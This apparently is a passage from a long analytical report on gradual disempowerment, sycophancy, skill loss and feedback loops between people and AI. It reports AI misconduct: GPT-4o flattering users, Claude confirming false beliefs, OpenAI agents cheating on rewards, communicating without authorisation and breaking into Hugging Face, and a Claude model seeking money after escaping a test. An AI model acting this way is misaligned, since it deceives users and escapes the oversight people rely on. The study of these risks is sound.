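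The collective effect depended on the recommender and the market. With one recommender on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total sales rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, the changes were small, and one recommender spread attention to less popular artists. A platform can therefore choose how much its loop concentrates demand, but if a recommender that concentrates demand more also brings in more sales, competition will push the platform towards using it.

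### What people reward

User ratings can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In a post on 2 May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test scores were good and the users who tried it liked it.

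Users' approval shaped the model during training, which is learning, and was also part of why the company chose this version over the old one, which is selection. The correction was quick because the change was sudden and easy to ridicule, but people might have accepted a more gradual change as normal.

Sycophancy can also make people want more of it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. The same answers made people trust, prefer and depend on the AI more.

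The most detailed evidence on how often chatbots mislead people in this way comes from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude in December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to rate the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over personal decisions and actions. The most common severe risk was false belief, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, such as that they were under surveillance, and Claude did. The user then built on the answer and asked again.

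At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe dangers of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

These figures mostly describe the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. They found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent a message that Claude had written and then told it, "it wasn't me". The ratings are also rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

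Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often expressed regret. Like the insurance customers, users can penalise only the harms they notice.

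High ratings don't necessarily make the next model worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of harmful ones by much. Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' taste for validation. El and Zou's experiments with simulated audiences suggest that a developer that relied more on ratings could get a worse result.

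The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A worsening loop could explain the rise, but so could more vulnerable people leaving ratings or users becoming more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

### What people can still do

People who want to correct an AI must be able to tell when it is wrong. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants diagnosed an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. People could do this well without help, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Yet participants who received its advice made more errors than those who worked alone. A warning gave some protection. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it.

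These experiments lasted for fewer than 100 images, so they are better evidence of misplaced trust than of lost skill. A 2025 study of doctors at four Polish clinics, by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, comes closer to measuring lost skill. The clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In the three months before, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other differences between the two periods may explain part of the fall.

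People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by satellite instead of the stars have lost a skill but can still go where they want. But an insurer's reviewers need their skill at judging claims to discover that the AI has gone wrong. Practice with an accurate AI may strengthen such skills, as it did for the participants who estimated moving dots.

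Employers may also stop paying for expertise that takes years to acquire. Suppose it takes five years to become a good claims reviewer, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that AI makes the skill worthless to employers. A trainee then has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ = 0.33) that employers will still want the skill when she finishes. The extra pay for experts would have to be roughly three times as high to make up for this risk. An insurer that pays for her training runs a similar risk, and a rival can hire her afterwards. Meanwhile, the AI settles the simple claims that beginners used to practise on.

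The damage would appear slowly because existing experts stay in their jobs. If an industry has 100 expert reviewers spread evenly across 30-year careers, and nobody replaces those who retire, about 67 are still working after ten years. Managers could stop the training in one budget meeting, but rebuilding it would take at least five years, with fewer experts left to teach.

A shortage of experts might solve the problem by raising their pay, but only if someone is willing to pay to have errors caught, and customers who don't know about wrongful refusals won't be. The argument also depends heavily on the pace of automation. If the yearly risk that a trainee's skill is automated is 3 percent instead of 20, she has an 86 percent chance of finding it still in demand.

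Competition could also reward people for not using the skills they have. Sharma and colleagues expect that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI acting alone. If the fastest teams are the ones where the human approves whatever the AI proposes, careful people will lose work to them.

### When the standard changes too

The reflexivity argument is that using AI may change what people want on reflection, which is the standard for measuring drift. If that standard shifts along with the system being measured, some of the most natural evidence about drift is hard to interpret.

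Suppose 70 percent of insurance customers want a person to read every refusal. Insurers end human review anyway, and five years later only 30 percent want it back. The change went against what most customers wanted at the time, but it matches what most of them want now. Customers may have learned that the AI is accurate, or they may have forgotten what reviewers used to do for them, and the survey results would be the same either way.

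An AI system can score better by serving people well or by changing them so that they are easier to please. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable. Even without such an incentive, developers who keep the versions that please people most will keep some that do so by changing people. Qiu and colleagues add that current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI cannot influence.

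Regret would be useful evidence, but the people who change most may not feel it. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to hold those beliefs. Those who expressed regret had kept enough of their earlier outlook to recognise that something was wrong.

But a change of values can also be legitimate. People's values change when they move abroad, have children or read a good book, and few would want to go back. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't evaluate beforehand. Holding people to their present values could deny them such experiences. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes that people should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If the insurers' customers gave equal weight to their old and new views,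 support for human review would be 50 percent. Pettigrew's approach prevents the latest preferences from deciding alone, but someone still has to choose the weights, and future values would count even if they came from manipulation.

Some evidence suggests that AI can change people's minds by fair means. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the effect of chatbot conversations on 4,088 Americans with that of deliberative polls, in which citizens study a policy and discuss it before giving their opinion. Across 65 policy questions, the conversations shifted average opinion in much the same way as the polls had. Individual answers moved by about 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale. Similar results don't prove that the process was equally fair, since a biased adviser can also lead people to a sensible conclusion. But they are a reason not to treat every change of opinion after talking to AI as manipulation.

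The reflexivity argument refutes the claim that satisfied users prove that nothing has gone wrong. It is weaker if we judge a change in users' views by how it came about. The insurers' customers could learn how often the AI wrongly refuses claims and how many of those errors reviewers used to catch, then retake the survey. If support for human review rises from 30 to 60 percent, much of the earlier decline came from ignorance. If it stays at 30 percent, there is good reason to think the customers changed their minds.

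### Assistants that remember who people were

If changing people's values is dangerous, it may seem safer for an AI to stick to the values they already have. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, show in a mathematical model that this has dangers of its own. Each person has values V and a personal assistant with a record M of those values. The surrounding social norms, E, change over time. In the simplest version,

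dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The person learns from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. The remaining parameter, α, sets how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its record. The paper calls this "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence, not how well the assistant serves the person.

If norms change at a constant speed v, a person without an assistant lags behind them by v/w. An assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ. With the paper's default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the lag doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. If α is 0.5 instead, the lag is six times as large as without an assistant.

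The person and the assistant fall behind together, so the person may not notice. The gap between them is only v/λ, or 0.02 in this example, however strong the assistant's influence is. In the model, people use an assistant less when it matches them badly, but with a gap this small they still use it more than 99 percent of the time. Sycophancy hides even larger gaps, so people keep using an assistant whose record is badly out of date.

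Sudden changes in social norms are harder to follow. After a large shock in one simulation, people whose assistants had little influence on them soon adapted, while those whose assistants had a strong influence remained far from the new norms and kept relying on their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. It is milder than the lock-in in Qiu's model because, in the simple equations, people eventually catch up if norms stop changing.

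Faster learning by the assistant reduces the lag. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while α stays at 0.1, the assistant increases the lag by 20 percent instead of 100. But an assistant that learns quickly also adopts a user's new delusion quickly, and the model cannot distinguish a delusion from a considered change of mind.

The model also treats current social norms as the best values to have, so a person who lags behind them is worse off by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Where most people use AI, the loop may have produced the norms, and a person who lags behind them may be the only one who remembers what the others used to want.

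Randomised trials, which Qiu and colleagues propose, could separate some of these effects. Researchers could give an assistant to some people now and to others a year later, and compare how the two groups' beliefs, ratings and skills change. Such a trial needs people whom AI has not yet influenced, and they are becoming harder to find.

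## Can drift spread through the economy, the state and culture?

If competition pushes insurers to drop human review, a government can order them to bring it back. That works only if officials answer to voters and voters can tell what they have lost. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken both conditions while it transforms firms. They use the title to mean a loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step. Critch's production web is mainly about companies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues give equal weight to the institutions that should keep companies in check. They don't assume that any AI seeks power or that AI systems conspire.

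### Six premises

1. Economies, states and cultures shape the future, and on the whole they give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line in two ways. They vote and choose what to buy, and they supply the labour and thought that institutions can't do without.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
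4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Companies, for example, can turn money into political influence and political influence into more money.
6. If all three move away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

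People have influence over institutions that need them, which is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people. An insurer that wanted to refuse valid claims today would need hundreds of employees to go along with it. Some would object or resign, and one might call a journalist, whereas a claims AI that simply follows the company's instructions would do none of these things.

People who lost their jobs would also have less influence as customers. Suppose an economy has 100 households. Wages make up 60 percent of all income and are divided equally among them. The other 40 percent goes to the ten households that own all the capital. The 90 households without capital receive 54 percent of all income, so companies have good reason to make what these households want. If wages disappear and nobody redistributes the profits, their share falls to zero. As for votes, Kulveit and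 colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent its citizens.

Being needed has never been enough to protect people, however. Slaveholders needed the labour of the people they enslaved, and in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many dictatorships have treated their people badly while relying on their work. He still thinks the argument is even stronger than the paper makes it. People can also keep some influence after they stop working. Pensioners do well out of many democracies because they vote, although they live in societies where other people still work. The safest claim is that a state which needs nobody's labour has one less reason to look after its citizens.

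### One trip round the loop

The example of the insurers can show how the economy, the state and culture might reinforce one another's drift, and how much has to go wrong first.

1. An insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI, and its profits rise. The AI must be cheaper even after the insurer pays for its mistakes, and the insurer must be able to keep the savings. If every rival automates too, competition may pass most of them on to customers.
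2. The insurer spends part of the profit on political campaigns, lobbyists and the media. This has to pay better than investing the money in the business. A looser rule would help its rivals just as much, so the insurers must also be few enough or organised enough to share the bill.
3. Legislators abolish the rule that a person must check a minimum share of refusals. For this, they must value the insurers' support more than they fear the voters. Alternatively, voters must have come to see automated refusals as normal, perhaps because the news they read and the AI assistants they consult present them that way.
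4. The insurers automate the remaining review. The rule must have been what held them back, rather than customers' wishes or the AI's errors.
5. The former reviewers earn less, their union loses members, and the government depends more on taxing the insurers' profits. The reviewers must fail to find equally good work, and losing their jobs must not turn them into more active opponents. If so, the next rule is easier to abolish.

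EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues compare this kind of influence to that of the tobacco industry, whose economic power extended into politics and culture. But many governments eventually restricted smoking while tobacco companies were still rich, so this kind of loop can be broken.

Even if every step of a loop works, further rounds may soon add little. Suppose the first round of automation adds $100 million to yearly profits, and each change in the rules allows a further round worth half as much as the last. The total gain levels off at $200 million. If each round is instead worth 10 percent more than the last, the gain reaches nearly $1.6 billion after ten rounds. The paper explains why such loops could exist but gives no probability or timetable.

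*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models governments that move from one visible crisis to the next. Analysts who work on prevention leave or move to emergency work, officials hand more decisions to AI, and eventually nobody can contest those decisions. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than from data on real governments. The mechanism is more useful than the figures because it explains how a state could lose the ability to regulate AI even if no company had bribed or lobbied anyone.

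### Would the owners lose control?

People own the companies, and will presumably own the AI. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen assumed in his response to the paper that owning AI means controlling it. The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes the fullest case of this kind in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. AI could also invest on people's behalf, so even owners who understand nothing about the new economy could keep up with it.

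This defence protects only people who have capital, which in the example means ten of the 100 households. Davidson accepts this and expects economic power to become far more concentrated, possibly without any of the winners trying to seize it. But Davidson doubts that everyone, including the owners, would lose out if developers had solved the technical problem of alignment, and guesses that outcome is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

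Kulveit replied in an online discussion that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing to fall back on if she loses her pension.

Income can also belong to someone who has no say over it. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its distant predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today it collects money in the king's name that he can't spend. Mowshowitz expects owners to give up control, as Critch's boards do, because exercising it slows them down.

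Owners who give up day-to-day decisions can still keep the proceeds, though, and Davidson sees no reason why competition should make AI systems into owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers corporations run by AI for human owners, suggests one possible reason. If such a company was doing well, its owner might choose to pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. This could transfer wealth to AI without theft or rebellion, but only if the AI has its own goals and works better when paid.

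Much depends on whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two groups of equal size grow by 10 percent a year, and one spends a tenth of its resources on making sure that its AI will obey it. If it does this only once, it remains 10 percent smaller than its rival. If staying in charge also lowers its growth to 9 percent a year, it is only about 36 percent as large as its rival after a century. Critics of the paper tend to expect a one-time setback, because well-aligned AI could compete as hard as any other AI and still leave final decisions to people. The paper's defenders expect another setback with every new system that people have to check.

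Losing relative influence need not be a disaster. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and that few people now regret it. The comparison fits a future in which people grow richer while AI grows richer still, but not the paper's final premise that people may no longer be able to feed themselves.

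### Leaders and their advisers

Like Shulman in the debate about the production web, Davidson expects truthful AI to warn the leaders of the main states and AI companies before they lose power. Davidson adds that these few dozen people deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Delegating to AI might even give people more control, if AI is better than they are at getting what they want.

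Kulveit argues that chief executives and prime ministers don't really control their institutions, but mostly serve the organisation's interests in return for status and some personal influence. An AI that works for a government could be loyal to the institution, in which case its leaders may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. Or it could be loyal to the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that a government can gain control at its citizens' expense, but that the government and its citizens can also lose control at the same time.

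Good advice might not help much either. Kulveit imagines a citizen who asks a wise and honest AI whether people are losing their influence. The AI says they are and that only a massive reform of government would help, but it can't help organise one because it has to follow rules the government enforces. This is more of a problem for ordinary citizens than for the leaders Davidson has in mind. Davidson points out that leaders could change what their AI is loyal to, as long as they act before they depend on it too heavily.

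Culture could make them less willing to act. Davidson expects people with money to determine what culture AI produces, and expects others to copy people who flourish rather than people addicted to their screens. Kulveit objects that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. The reflexivity argument raises the same difficulty. Anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence the opinions of the very rich.

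Davidson's attempt to strengthen the paper's argument relies on this kind of cultural change. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers, who increasingly prefer AI that plays down the long-term risks. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and those who still want truthful AI become a shrinking minority. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports hearing something similar in San Francisco, where an employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option. A few conversations in one city don't establish a cultural trend, but they are relevant because these people build the systems.

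Culture could drift even without autonomous AI. Sharma and colleagues expect human-AI teams to compete with unaided workers, and those teams might win even if what they produce reflects human values less well.

### Would people let it happen?

History complicates Kulveit's example of the kings. Critics in the same discussion noted that Charles I was executed after a conflict with Parliament and that James II was deposed. People would notice if they lost power to AI in the same way.

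*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out this sort of conflict. Jedlička finds that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for protection against AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

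Countries also differ. The European Union regulates markets more strictly than the United States and protects workers more, while the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, rather than to disempower everyone in the same way.

People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sudden change in society caused by people expecting AI to surpass them. A prediction of disempowerment could then alarm enough people to keep it from coming true. One small sign of such alarm is CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October.

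The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that each means of defence is under pressure too. People might use the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from automation will use their money to influence the state. Mowshowitz adds that strikes and revolts succeed partly because rulers need people to go back to work. The Hollywood writers could bargain because the studios needed scripts, but a strike will lose most of its force once AI can write scripts that audiences like as much.

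Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička's historical cases suggest that it often comes early but also often fails. The loom-breakers and the farm labourers had little lasting effect. Jedlička also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and that past luck with technology may not last. The critique makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

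### What firms have delegated so far

If AI were making workers dispensable, hiring should suffer first in the jobs that AI does best. Entry-level jobs of this kind have declined, but the cause is uncertain. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16 percent decline had occurred by June 2023. Frank and colleagues consider it unlikely that companies automated hundreds of thousands of jobs so quickly, and blame higher interest rates and cutbacks at large technology companies. But more than half of the decline came later, so AI may have contributed to that part.

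Most companies that use AI don't yet have extra profits from it to spend on politics. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey cited by Columbia SIPA (2026), companies reported that AI had raised their productivity by only 1.8 percent in 2025. The loop could more plausibly start with the companies that build AI. Private investment in American AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, and Jedlička, although critical of the scenario, thinks the industry can already influence lawmakers.

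These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. An MIT study described in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) estimates that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the study's tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time, at a minimally sufficient level of quality. People would still have to find and fix the failures. If a job consists of ten tasks and AI succeeds at each 90 percent of the time, it completes all ten only 35 percent of the time, assuming that the failures are independent.

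Inside firms, people seem to be moving into supervisory work. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Where these companies used generative AI, employees did fewer tasks themselves and spent more time supervising. For example, some customer service staff now monitor a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves.

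Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools let beginners do the work of experts, while others needed as much expertise as before, or more. Supervising machines can be well paid, as in a nuclear plant, or tedious, as it often is in factories. The companies made very different choices, which is evidence against the idea that competition leaves employers only one way to use AI. But the study covers only the first three years of experiments, and these differences may shrink if one approach proves much more profitable.

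The study measured what people do at work, which is a poor guide to how much influence they have. Suppose an insurer moves a reviewer from deciding 20 claims a day to supervising an AI that decides 400. She may have more influence than before if she can stop any payment or refusal and managers retrain the AI when she finds a pattern of errors, but she has less if she gets 70 seconds for each claim and her manager questions every objection. Her job title and place in the process are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to record how often an objection changes the outcome.

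Even strong supervision may weaken over time. Supervisors may lose skill, as the Polish bowel examinations suggest. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi also warn, in a 2026 position paper that EconoTimes summarises, that people who must constantly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention.

The companies that make AI plan to delegate the most work to it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research and development as possible to AI within about two years. People would eventually only read experiment results and review reports written by AI. Mistakes they missed could affect many other firms, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to a survey cited in *Reframing AI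 Loss of Control*.

None of this is evidence that people have lost their influence over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered when they can no longer shape important decisions and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. An insurer that regrets automating its claims reviews can still hire people to do them, as long as some people know how and the law lets customers demand human review.

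## Is this risk larger or smaller than that of autonomous AI acting alone?

Autonomous AI is clearly more dangerous in that it can be harder to reverse. An insurer can undo its automation, but nobody can easily recall an AI that has copied itself to computers its owner doesn't control. However, people usually recognise a break-in as a problem and try to stop it, while an insurer that treats its customers worse each year may report record profits. Which risk is larger depends on which of these differences one considers, and on whether people can still withdraw their cooperation when they need to.

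### Point by point

| Point | Autonomous AI | Coupled human-AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What must go wrong | An AI pursues a harmful aim or uses harmful means, and safeguards don't stop it | Customers, managers or voters reward the wrong thing, and nobody corrects it |
| How capable the AI must be | Able to act over many steps and get past defences, and far more capable for a global catastrophe | Good enough for people to rely on, and for the worst outcome, able to replace most human work |
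| Speed | Hours to weeks once it starts | Usually years or decades |
| Visibility | People recognise a break-in, unless the AI hides it | Each step looks ordinary, and profits or ratings may rise |
| Who can stop it | Whoever controls the computers | Many people together, but few of them alone |
| Reversibility | Good until copies escape, then poor | Good at first, worse as skills and alternatives disappear |
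| Worst outcome | Human extinction | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |
| Remedy | Better alignment, monitoring and isolation | Different rewards, shared rules and preserved skills |

Many conditions would have to hold together for an autonomous AI to cause a global catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, is a failure-mode analysis, so it traces how harm could spread and which barriers would have to fail. For an AI acting alone, it considers capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and how weak the safeguards are. An AI that excels at mathematics but can only answer questions is very capable, yet has little autonomy or access. Extinction would need a further explanation, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on the infrastructure that an AI could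 disrupt.

Coupled drift can begin with much weaker AI than the risk from autonomous AI acting alone requires. For example, an AI that processes claims only has to be cheap, and accurate enough that managers stop checking it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the competence that AI needs for a gradual loss of control as "variable". The worst outcome requires more capable AI, because people lose most of their bargaining power only when AI can do most of their work.

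Drift gives people more time to respond than an autonomous AI acting alone does, but the need to respond is less obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took about four days to get from a new message board to broad access to Hugging Face's systems, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the earlier calculation about insurers, human review took twenty years to fall from 50 to 28 percent of the industry. A regulator could easily act within twenty years, but might never see anything that seemed to require it.

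Autonomous misbehaviour can go unnoticed too. OpenAI's agents left their first message in May, two months before the break-in. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an outside investigator called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If more capable AI hides such activity better, autonomous misbehaviour will become as hard to detect as drift.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test runs and quarantine the model on its own, and it did. But no single insurer can restore human review across an industry, and no engineer can fix the problem before the AI goes on sale. *Dimensional Characterization* argues that managing gradual loss of control depends in large part on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

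### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than people, that wipes out humanity or permanently limits its future. An accumulative catastrophe happens when smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up past a critical threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies mass unemployment, concentration of power and the loss of human abilities as accumulative risks.

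An accumulative catastrophe can still end suddenly. Suppose a country needs 1,000 experienced claims reviewers to repair the damage from a faulty AI update. It starts with 3,000 and loses 10 percent of those left each year, so it has fewer than 1,000 after eleven years. Nobody notices the shortage while the AI works. The country recovers from a faulty update in year five, but not from the same update in year fifteen. An investigator who looks only at the update will blame a software error and miss the loss of reviewers.

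The distinction concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, not who causes it, so it applies to both coupled and autonomous systems. Critch's two countries, whose officials have public orders to retaliate, are a coupled system that a single false alarm can destroy. AI that went feral and spread slowly over many years would be an autonomous system whose risk is accumulative.

The failure-mode analysis makes a similar division using probabilities. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be a permanent loss, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

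P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the probability that people avoid every kind of permanent loss even though the catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent and Q is 80 percent, so catastrophes contribute 1 percent. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe contributes another 2 percent, the total is 3 percent, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss two thirds of it. These figures are invented, since the Sienickis give no estimates. Their equation also doesn't separate coupled from autonomous causes, because either could contribute to both terms.

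### How coupling can protect people

People slow AI down. If a person has to approve each step, others have time to notice a mistake before the next step. People also control most of what AI needs, including electricity, chips, money and legal permission to operate. In Lo and Zhao's model, this dependence can favour AI that helps people.

Companies have shown that they can withdraw some of these resources. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, despite the considerable expense and delay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes similar measures at Anthropic, but notes that neither company is stopping.

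How quickly withdrawal works depends on what people withdraw. Cutting the power stops a data centre immediately. If people instead stop repairing it and 5 percent of the remaining servers fail each year, about 60 percent still work after ten years.

People must also be able to manage without the AI. An insurer that settles 4,000 claims a day needs ten supervisors if each oversees 400 AI decisions, but 200 reviewers if each decides 20 claims without the AI. It can't switch the AI off for long unless it can find 190 more people who know the work.

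Involving more people doesn't always add protection. Suppose ten managers must all approve a harmful change, and each independently refuses 10 percent of the time. They block the change 65 percent of the time. If approval from any one of them is enough, they block it only when all ten refuse, which happens once in ten billion times. Several managers inside an insurer may each hold a veto, but in a competitive market, one insurer that drops human review can put pressure on all the others.

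### How coupling can make the danger greater

An AI that acts alone has to find its own money and computers. A September 2026 report from Anthropic describes a Claude model that reached the internet during a test and looked for money to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It failed, but then found a free way around the problem. An AI that works for a company doesn't have this difficulty, because the company pays its bills, signs contracts and hires lawyers if someone sues.

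The company's AI also has defenders. Few people would object if the police shut down a program that was robbing banks. If a regulator tried to shut down a claims AI, the insurer's shareholders would probably object, and so would customers who like getting their money within a minute. Some of these customers would have a good case, since the AI serves them well.

Drift doesn't require a hostile goal either, so better alignment might not prevent it. If researchers learned to make every AI do exactly what its operator asked, the danger from autonomous AI would fall sharply, but an insurer's AI would still cut costs as its managers asked. An honest AI might warn the managers where this was leading, as Christiano and Davidson expect, but the managers could fear their competitors more than the outcome it warned of.

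Harm of this sort can also look like success. When an insurer wrongly refuses more claims each year, its costs fall, and the manager responsible may get a bonus. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research firms METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

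The arguments for and against coupling are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Human control over electricity and computers makes a sudden takeover less likely. It does little to stop people from slowly losing influence, because they have no reason to cut off a system that seems to serve them. As long as people can still manage without AI, coupling probably lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of lasting harm short of extinction.

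### Which part was the model's, and which the organisation's?

In real incidents, the two risks are hard to separate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for answers to the security puzzles in their test. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the puzzles the agents discussed on their message board.

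Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others refused to take part, so the situation alone didn't determine what an agent would do.

OpenAI's choices also mattered. It ran the tests without many of the protections in its customers' versions, and without the monitors that scan a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the models up to a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and possibly less likely still. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant those signs were.

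Some causes lie in both the model and the organisation. Cheating became more common during one training run, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work in teams. By July both behaviours were habits of the model, but people had chosen the tasks and rewards that helped form them.

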